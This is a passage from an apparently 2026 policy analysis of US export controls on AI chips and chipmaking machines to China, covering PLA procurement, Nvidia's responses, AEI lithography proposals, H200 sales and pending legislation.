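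Universities are another channel. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026 by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted US-designed chips in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The buyers were universities and research institutes rather than PLA units, and many of the stated purposes were civilian, such as medical AI at a Peking University hospital. C4ADS argues that academic status can hide military ties, but some of the ties it cites are loose. For example, it calls Peking University's connection to the defense industry "indirect." One of its published examples, from Shanghai Maritime University, was a tender that had no winner yet. In September C4ADS (2026) added that its findings "almost certainly understate" the flow of chips, because it had counted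 only those that documents named explicitly.

The military connection is stronger at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200 chips, a still more powerful Nvidia model, for about $123,000, according to Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Washington had begun to license some H200 exports to China that January, but the separate restrictions on listed organizations still applied. The chips were for the university's management school, which is not an obvious place for weapons research. In April, another of the university's institutes paid for computing services with at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations to design missiles,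 but also bridges and wind turbines.

Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill an order before they announce the winner. An award is therefore somewhat better evidence of supply than a request. Evidence of use is rarer. Reuters reported in 2025 that patents filed as recently as June of that year showed military-linked research institutes using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, but it could not tell whether the institutes had acquired the chips before the US restrictions.

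### American computing power inside Chinese AI models

Drawing on CSET's continuing analysis of PLA procurement, McFaul and Bresnick argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) that the PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any. Chinese companies train AI models on these chips, and the PLA then orders systems built on those models.

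In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit requested a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

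This extends the 2022 point about finished systems and makes it more serious. In 2020 a company might have trained one recognition program for one military customer, but a large language model can serve thousands of customers at once. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can use them without a contract. End-user controls on chips can't prevent this unless they also cover the civilian companies that train the models. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that limiting those companies' access to American computing power would slow the PLA too.

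The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It depends on how much worse Chinese models would be without American chips, and on how much that difference would matter to a military unit that mainly wants translation or document searches. Some Chinese companies, including Zhipu, have reportedly begun training models on domestic chips.

McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help simulate how objects appear to radar-type sensors and infrared cameras, using AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not show how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of them require domestic technology.

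### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that the Chinese military needs its products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. After the WireScreen study, a spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs," since China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare." Nvidia also told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on at least 100,000 chips, far more than the military had asked for.

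The PLA has sought more than "a few dozen" chips. The 2025 H100 request alone was for sixteen, and WireScreen found more than 540 records that name a model. The figure may be accurate for chips delivered, since nobody has published a count of those. The 100,000-chip comparison is less useful, because companies need clusters of that size to train and serve the most advanced models, while the PLA's known requests are mostly for smaller jobs. Sixteen H100s are enough to run the models the laboratory named, and four servers are enough to crack many passwords.

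Nvidia has a better case on domestic supply. The Times reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) cites a lower figure of 750,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips, which amount to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Even 750,000 chips would easily cover every military request in these studies. Beijing could probably supply the PLA first, though that would leave fewer chips for the Chinese companies that want them.

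The PLA is now also buying Chinese chips, though CSET found no evidence of this in 2020. Defense contractors such as Shanxi 100 Trust advertise their use of Huawei's Ascend processors, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Military buyers still ask for restricted American chips, most likely because Chinese processors lag behind. A US congressional commission gave this explanation in November 2026, as AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported. Some units may also have software written for Nvidia hardware that would be inconvenient to convert.

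The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply buyers that are on the Entity List or have military ties. The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and some of Nvidia's less powerful products remain legal to sell even to listed universities. Nvidia replied that membership in its partner network does not mean a company receives its products. Fedasiuk told The Wire China that Nvidia "should be doing more due diligence" on where its chips go.

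Nvidia's point about small numbers also doesn't address the argument about AI models. The Wire China cites research by Epoch AI on 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, which found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than nine in ten of them. Bresnick thinks tighter controls would therefore hurt the PLA, but he doesn't expect them to cripple its AI plans. Several military uses, particularly those based on computer vision, don't require advanced chips, and he regards export controls as a way to give the Pentagon more time.

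## His export-control proposals since 2025: chipmaking machines and sales of Nvidia chips

At AEI, Fedasiuk has written less about what the PLA buys and more about how many advanced chips China can make or import. His most detailed proposal is *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 AEI report he wrote with Julia Torres, a research assistant there. They argue that the United States and its allies have kept the newest chipmaking machines out of China but let it buy hundreds of the previous generation, which can print chips that are nearly as good.

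### How older machines print advanced chips

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the surface. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019.

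The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. The finest spacing a machine can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. DUV immersion lithography puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture from about 0.9 to 1.35. Even so, one exposure can't print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometers, which is too coarse for the densest layers of a "7-nanometer" chip. (The name refers to a generation of chips and not to the size of any part.)

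Multi-patterning gets around this limit. To make parallel lines 40 nanometers apart, for example, the factory prints every second line, 80 nanometers apart, and etches them. It then shifts the pattern by 40 nanometers and prints the remaining lines. Every extra exposure takes machine time. It also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, and a misaligned exposure can ruin the chips.

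SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometer chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that its next process, at 5 nanometers, costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips it produces may work. If the extra cost is per wafer and 80 percent of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip would cost about six times as much. SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been willing to pay that, though few companies would.

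### How many wafers the machines could print

ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres assume that 70 percent, or about 90 machines, went to China. They put each machine's maximum output at 2.4 million passes over a wafer per year, based on running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. Ninety machines could therefore make 216 million passes a year. A 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, so if these machines did every step, they could print at most 2.7 million wafers a year.

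The AEI report says "several million" without showing a calculation, and its own assumptions imply a lower number. It assumes that a Chinese factory needs one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, which would reduce 2.7 million to between 1.35 million and 1.8 million, before any downtime. "Several million" is possible if simpler machines print the coarser layers. If the immersion machines printed only the dozen most critical layers, with two to four exposures each, 216 million passes would be enough for 4.5 million to 9 million wafers.

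Either way, the estimate assumes that all 90 machines make only advanced chips, which is probably wrong. Ball (2025) pointed out in written testimony to the House of Representatives that immersion machines can make both 7-nanometer chips and much older 28-nanometer ones, which go into products such as cars.

The 70 percent figure comes from CNAS (2025) and is consistent with ASML's revenue. The company sold nearly $12 billion of goods and services to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that 90 immersion machines would cost $5 billion to $7 billion, about half of those sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* also found that ASML sold a majority of its immersion machines to China. This evidence doesn't confirm the exact share. A bare majority would be about 66 machines, which would put the ceiling just under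 2 million wafers.

Huawei needs far fewer wafers than that. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a processor's calculations. A standard wafer holds about 60 dies of the size that large AI chips use. At a 20 percent yield, 12 of them would work, and Huawei would need roughly 130,000 wafers. That is about a tenth of the lowest full-fleet estimate above, so the report's conclusion that China already has enough machines for Huawei's target holds up well even though its wafer estimate is loose.

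Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors combines two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 processors, close to the 750,000 that Bresnick cites. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, wrote in July that Huawei was about to produce advanced AI chips "by the millions," which fits 1.6 million dies better than 800,000 processors.

### Whether memory is the tighter limit

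If the machines can print ten times what Huawei needs, something else must be limiting its production, and many analysts think it is memory. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the logic dies and feed them data. A factory that prints millions of logic dies will still have few processors to sell if it can't get enough of these stacks.

Fedasiuk and Torres also name memory and packaging (assembling the parts into one unit) as bottlenecks, but they call logic the most consequential and the hardest to replicate. The title of one of their sources, a September 2025 article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead calls high-bandwidth memory "the bottleneck." Another source, from Tom's Hardware, lists both memory and factory capacity as major limits.

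For 2026, the memory view seems stronger. Lithography could matter more later if Chinese companies learn to make enough memory and Huawei's targets keep rising. Immersion machines also print memory chips, so fewer machines could slow China's memory makers. Fedasiuk and Torres do not make this argument, though it would help their case.

Huawei's past output is also uncertain. The AEI report puts its 2025 shipments at 800,000 AI processors, but the source is a newspaper article from April of that year, so the number was a forecast. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected only about 200,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*. The figures may differ partly because they count different chips, since Fedasiuk and Torres say most of the 800,000 used dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. As that stock runs out, Huawei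 will depend on Chinese factories.

### The three proposals

Fedasiuk and Torres first propose controlling the machines by capability. The Dutch government restricts many immersion machines but still lets some, such as ASML's NXT:1980i, go to certain Chinese firms for older chips, as Ball told Congress. Under the AEI proposal, BIS would ignore the buyer's stated purpose and set limits by measurable features, such as the lens aperture and how accurately the machine aligns one layer with another.

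A speed limit on chips separates gaming cards from data-center processors fairly well, but civilian and AI uses are harder to separate for chipmaking machines, because one immersion machine can print chips for both cars and AI. Fedasiuk and Torres say their controls would not stop every immersion machine. They add that most of the machines China bought belong to the NXT:1980 series, so a limit strict enough to have much effect would probably stop most of the trade, including machines that would have made car chips.

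Their main example is also weak. To show that the danger is "not just theoretical," they write that SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28-nanometer chips to make 7-nanometer ones. But the article they cite is about China's first homegrown immersion machine, which no export control would have stopped.

Fedasiuk and Torres's second proposal is a countrywide presumption of denial, under which BIS would refuse by default any buyer in China. Current rules ban advanced DUV machines for particular Chinese companies but otherwise allow them into China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. An unlisted company can therefore buy machines that SMIC's most advanced factories cannot. Fedasiuk and Torres would also ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the presumption. If they declined, Washington could use its foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to foreign goods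 made with American technology. ASML's machines would be covered because they use light sources from Cymer, a company in California.

The third proposal would limit servicing. The machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. Limiting servicing is the only one of the three measures that would affect the several hundred machines already there. By the report's numbers, those machines are enough for Huawei's 2026 target, so this measure would do far more in the next few years than refusing new sales. The difference depends on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines themselves. They have reportedly built some of their own tools for making 7-nanometer chips on ASML's older equipment.

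Fedasiuk and Torres concede that all this would cost ASML revenue and cause "deep diplomatic friction" with the Netherlands. Allies could see the foreign direct product rules as overreach, and China would likely retaliate. The report says that doing nothing would be "far costlier" but doesn't estimate either cost. Retaliation has already worked once, according to Bresnick, when Beijing's export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, "spooked" the Trump administration into a softer technology policy.

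### Selling Nvidia's H200 to China

While Fedasiuk and Torres argued for tighter controls on chipmaking machines, the administration was loosening controls on chips. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to meet earlier US limits, then lifted the ban within months. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200, as CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* recounts. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for chips up to that level case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, more than the number of processors Huawei hopes to make this year.

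Fedasiuk's October 2026 essay on AI exports rules out China as a customer for advanced computing power, which seems to exclude H200 sales. The April AEI report does not discuss these sales. It cites the January rule only as an example of a control that uses technical thresholds. But a million H200s would undo much of the intended effect of the report's proposed restrictions on lithography machines.

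Supporters of the sales expect them to weaken China's own chip industry. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the sales would take money from Chinese competitors, pay for American research into the next generation of chips, and keep leading Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF, a Washington think tank with some corporate funding, objected only to the US government's 25 percent charge on each sale. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, by ITIF's president, Castro (2026), argues that even reports of military buyers seeking Nvidia chips do not justify tighter controls.

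Hsu argues instead, in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, that denying China individual chips matters less strategically than it once did, and that data centers, electricity and the speed of deployment now matter more. If the whole contest has moved away from chips, that would also weaken the case for controls on chipmaking machines. But data centers need chips, and Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's suggests that they still don't have enough.

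Beijing's response fits poorly with the dependence argument. In May 2026 Lutnick testified that no H200 sales had been completed and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times that favored the sales. Washington had ended its outright ban by then. China has pursued self-reliance both when the United States refused to sell and when it offered to, so American sales policy probably influences that choice less than either side of the debate assumes.

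Some sales did go through later in the year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

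As of early December 2026, it is still legal to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, but Nvidia is not shipping it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes withdrawal of the licenses as one possible future.

### Washington's turn in November

BIS tightened other controls in November with a rule closing a gap that had let Chinese AI developers rent American chips in overseas data centers. Operators that use advanced chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand to serve Chinese customers now need a license, and existing sites have 90 days to get one, according to Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI.

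BIS also added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, to the Entity List. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department had stalled the listing for months and acted only after a scandal over the relationship between a Megaspeed executive and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned over the scandal, but Nvidia reinstated him on November 23 after Trump intervened. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes Huang as one of the most influential advocates of technology ties between the United States and China.

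The main bill on chipmaking machines is the MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group of 15 members of Congress introduced in spring 2026. It would ban selling or servicing essential chipmaking tools bound for China, including DUV immersion machines, and sets a period for diplomacy before the United States would act alone. Fedasiuk and Torres present their proposals as a complement to the bill. The Chip Security Act aims to stop illegal shipment and diversion of chips. It was moving through Congress in April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export-control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

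Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026) reported that in late November Congress was still coordinating three proposals to restrict technology exports to China, so the main bills were apparently still pending. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Analysts expect the new Congress, which Democrats will control, to favor tighter chip controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). The White House wants steadier relations with Beijing, so a bill could pass and still face a veto.

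Rhodium's forecasts give some idea of how controls on chips and on chipmaking machines work together. Rhodium compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad. The strict scenario includes tighter enforcement and an end to H200 licenses. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent American computing power through big US cloud providers.

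| US policy on chips | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows quickly, strict chip controls give the US a much smaller lead. This supports Fedasiuk's concern with chipmaking machines, but the forecasts don't test his proposals, and a shortage of memory could slow Chinese production just as a shortage of machines could.

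### Chinese models and talks with Beijing

Fedasiuk's other recent essays deal more with AI models than with hardware. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will probably not stay free to download. That would matter more to foreign users than to the PLA, which could presumably still get the models from their Chinese developers.

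In AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026), he calls for action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from American computing power without buying or renting a chip, so neither chip controls nor machine controls would stop it. Parekh writes that DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated in October that the American lead could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if distillation ended completely.

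In *MAD problem* (2026), an article on AI diplomacy published before Trump and Xi met in May, Fedasiuk suggests that Chinese officials' stated concerns about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad." The article offers some support for this view. According to people familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva, China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. That shows that China was willing to use safety as leverage, but it may still take the risk seriously.

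Karson Elmgren, who wrote *Silicon Twist* with Fedasiuk, is more hopeful in the same article. He thinks the two countries might respond sensibly to the same technical research even without a formal agreement. Fedasiuk has not dismissed talks altogether, and in September he went on the BBC to discuss possible areas of cooperation.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022 Fedasiuk and his coauthors opposed an embargo on AI chips, in part because of the cost to American companies. In 2026 he wants Washington to refuse almost all sales of advanced lithography machines to China. This is compatible with his earlier position on chips, which American companies design and sell, because a Dutch company makes the machines. In both cases he wanted the government to choose which goods to control based on their technical features.

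His view on chips themselves has become stricter. The 2022 proposal would have had governments screen buyers of important AI chips, which implied that an ordinary Chinese company could still get them. His 2026 essay on exports excludes China altogether. He has also become more willing to pressure allies. In 2022 he expected partners to join voluntarily, while the AEI report treats the foreign direct product rules as a fallback if they refuse.

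Events since 2022 may explain some of this. The October 2022 rule was close to an embargo on the most powerful chips, and Nvidia still grew enormously. Cooperation with allies went less smoothly. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement on lithography in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to more of the immersion machines until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stockpile these machines.
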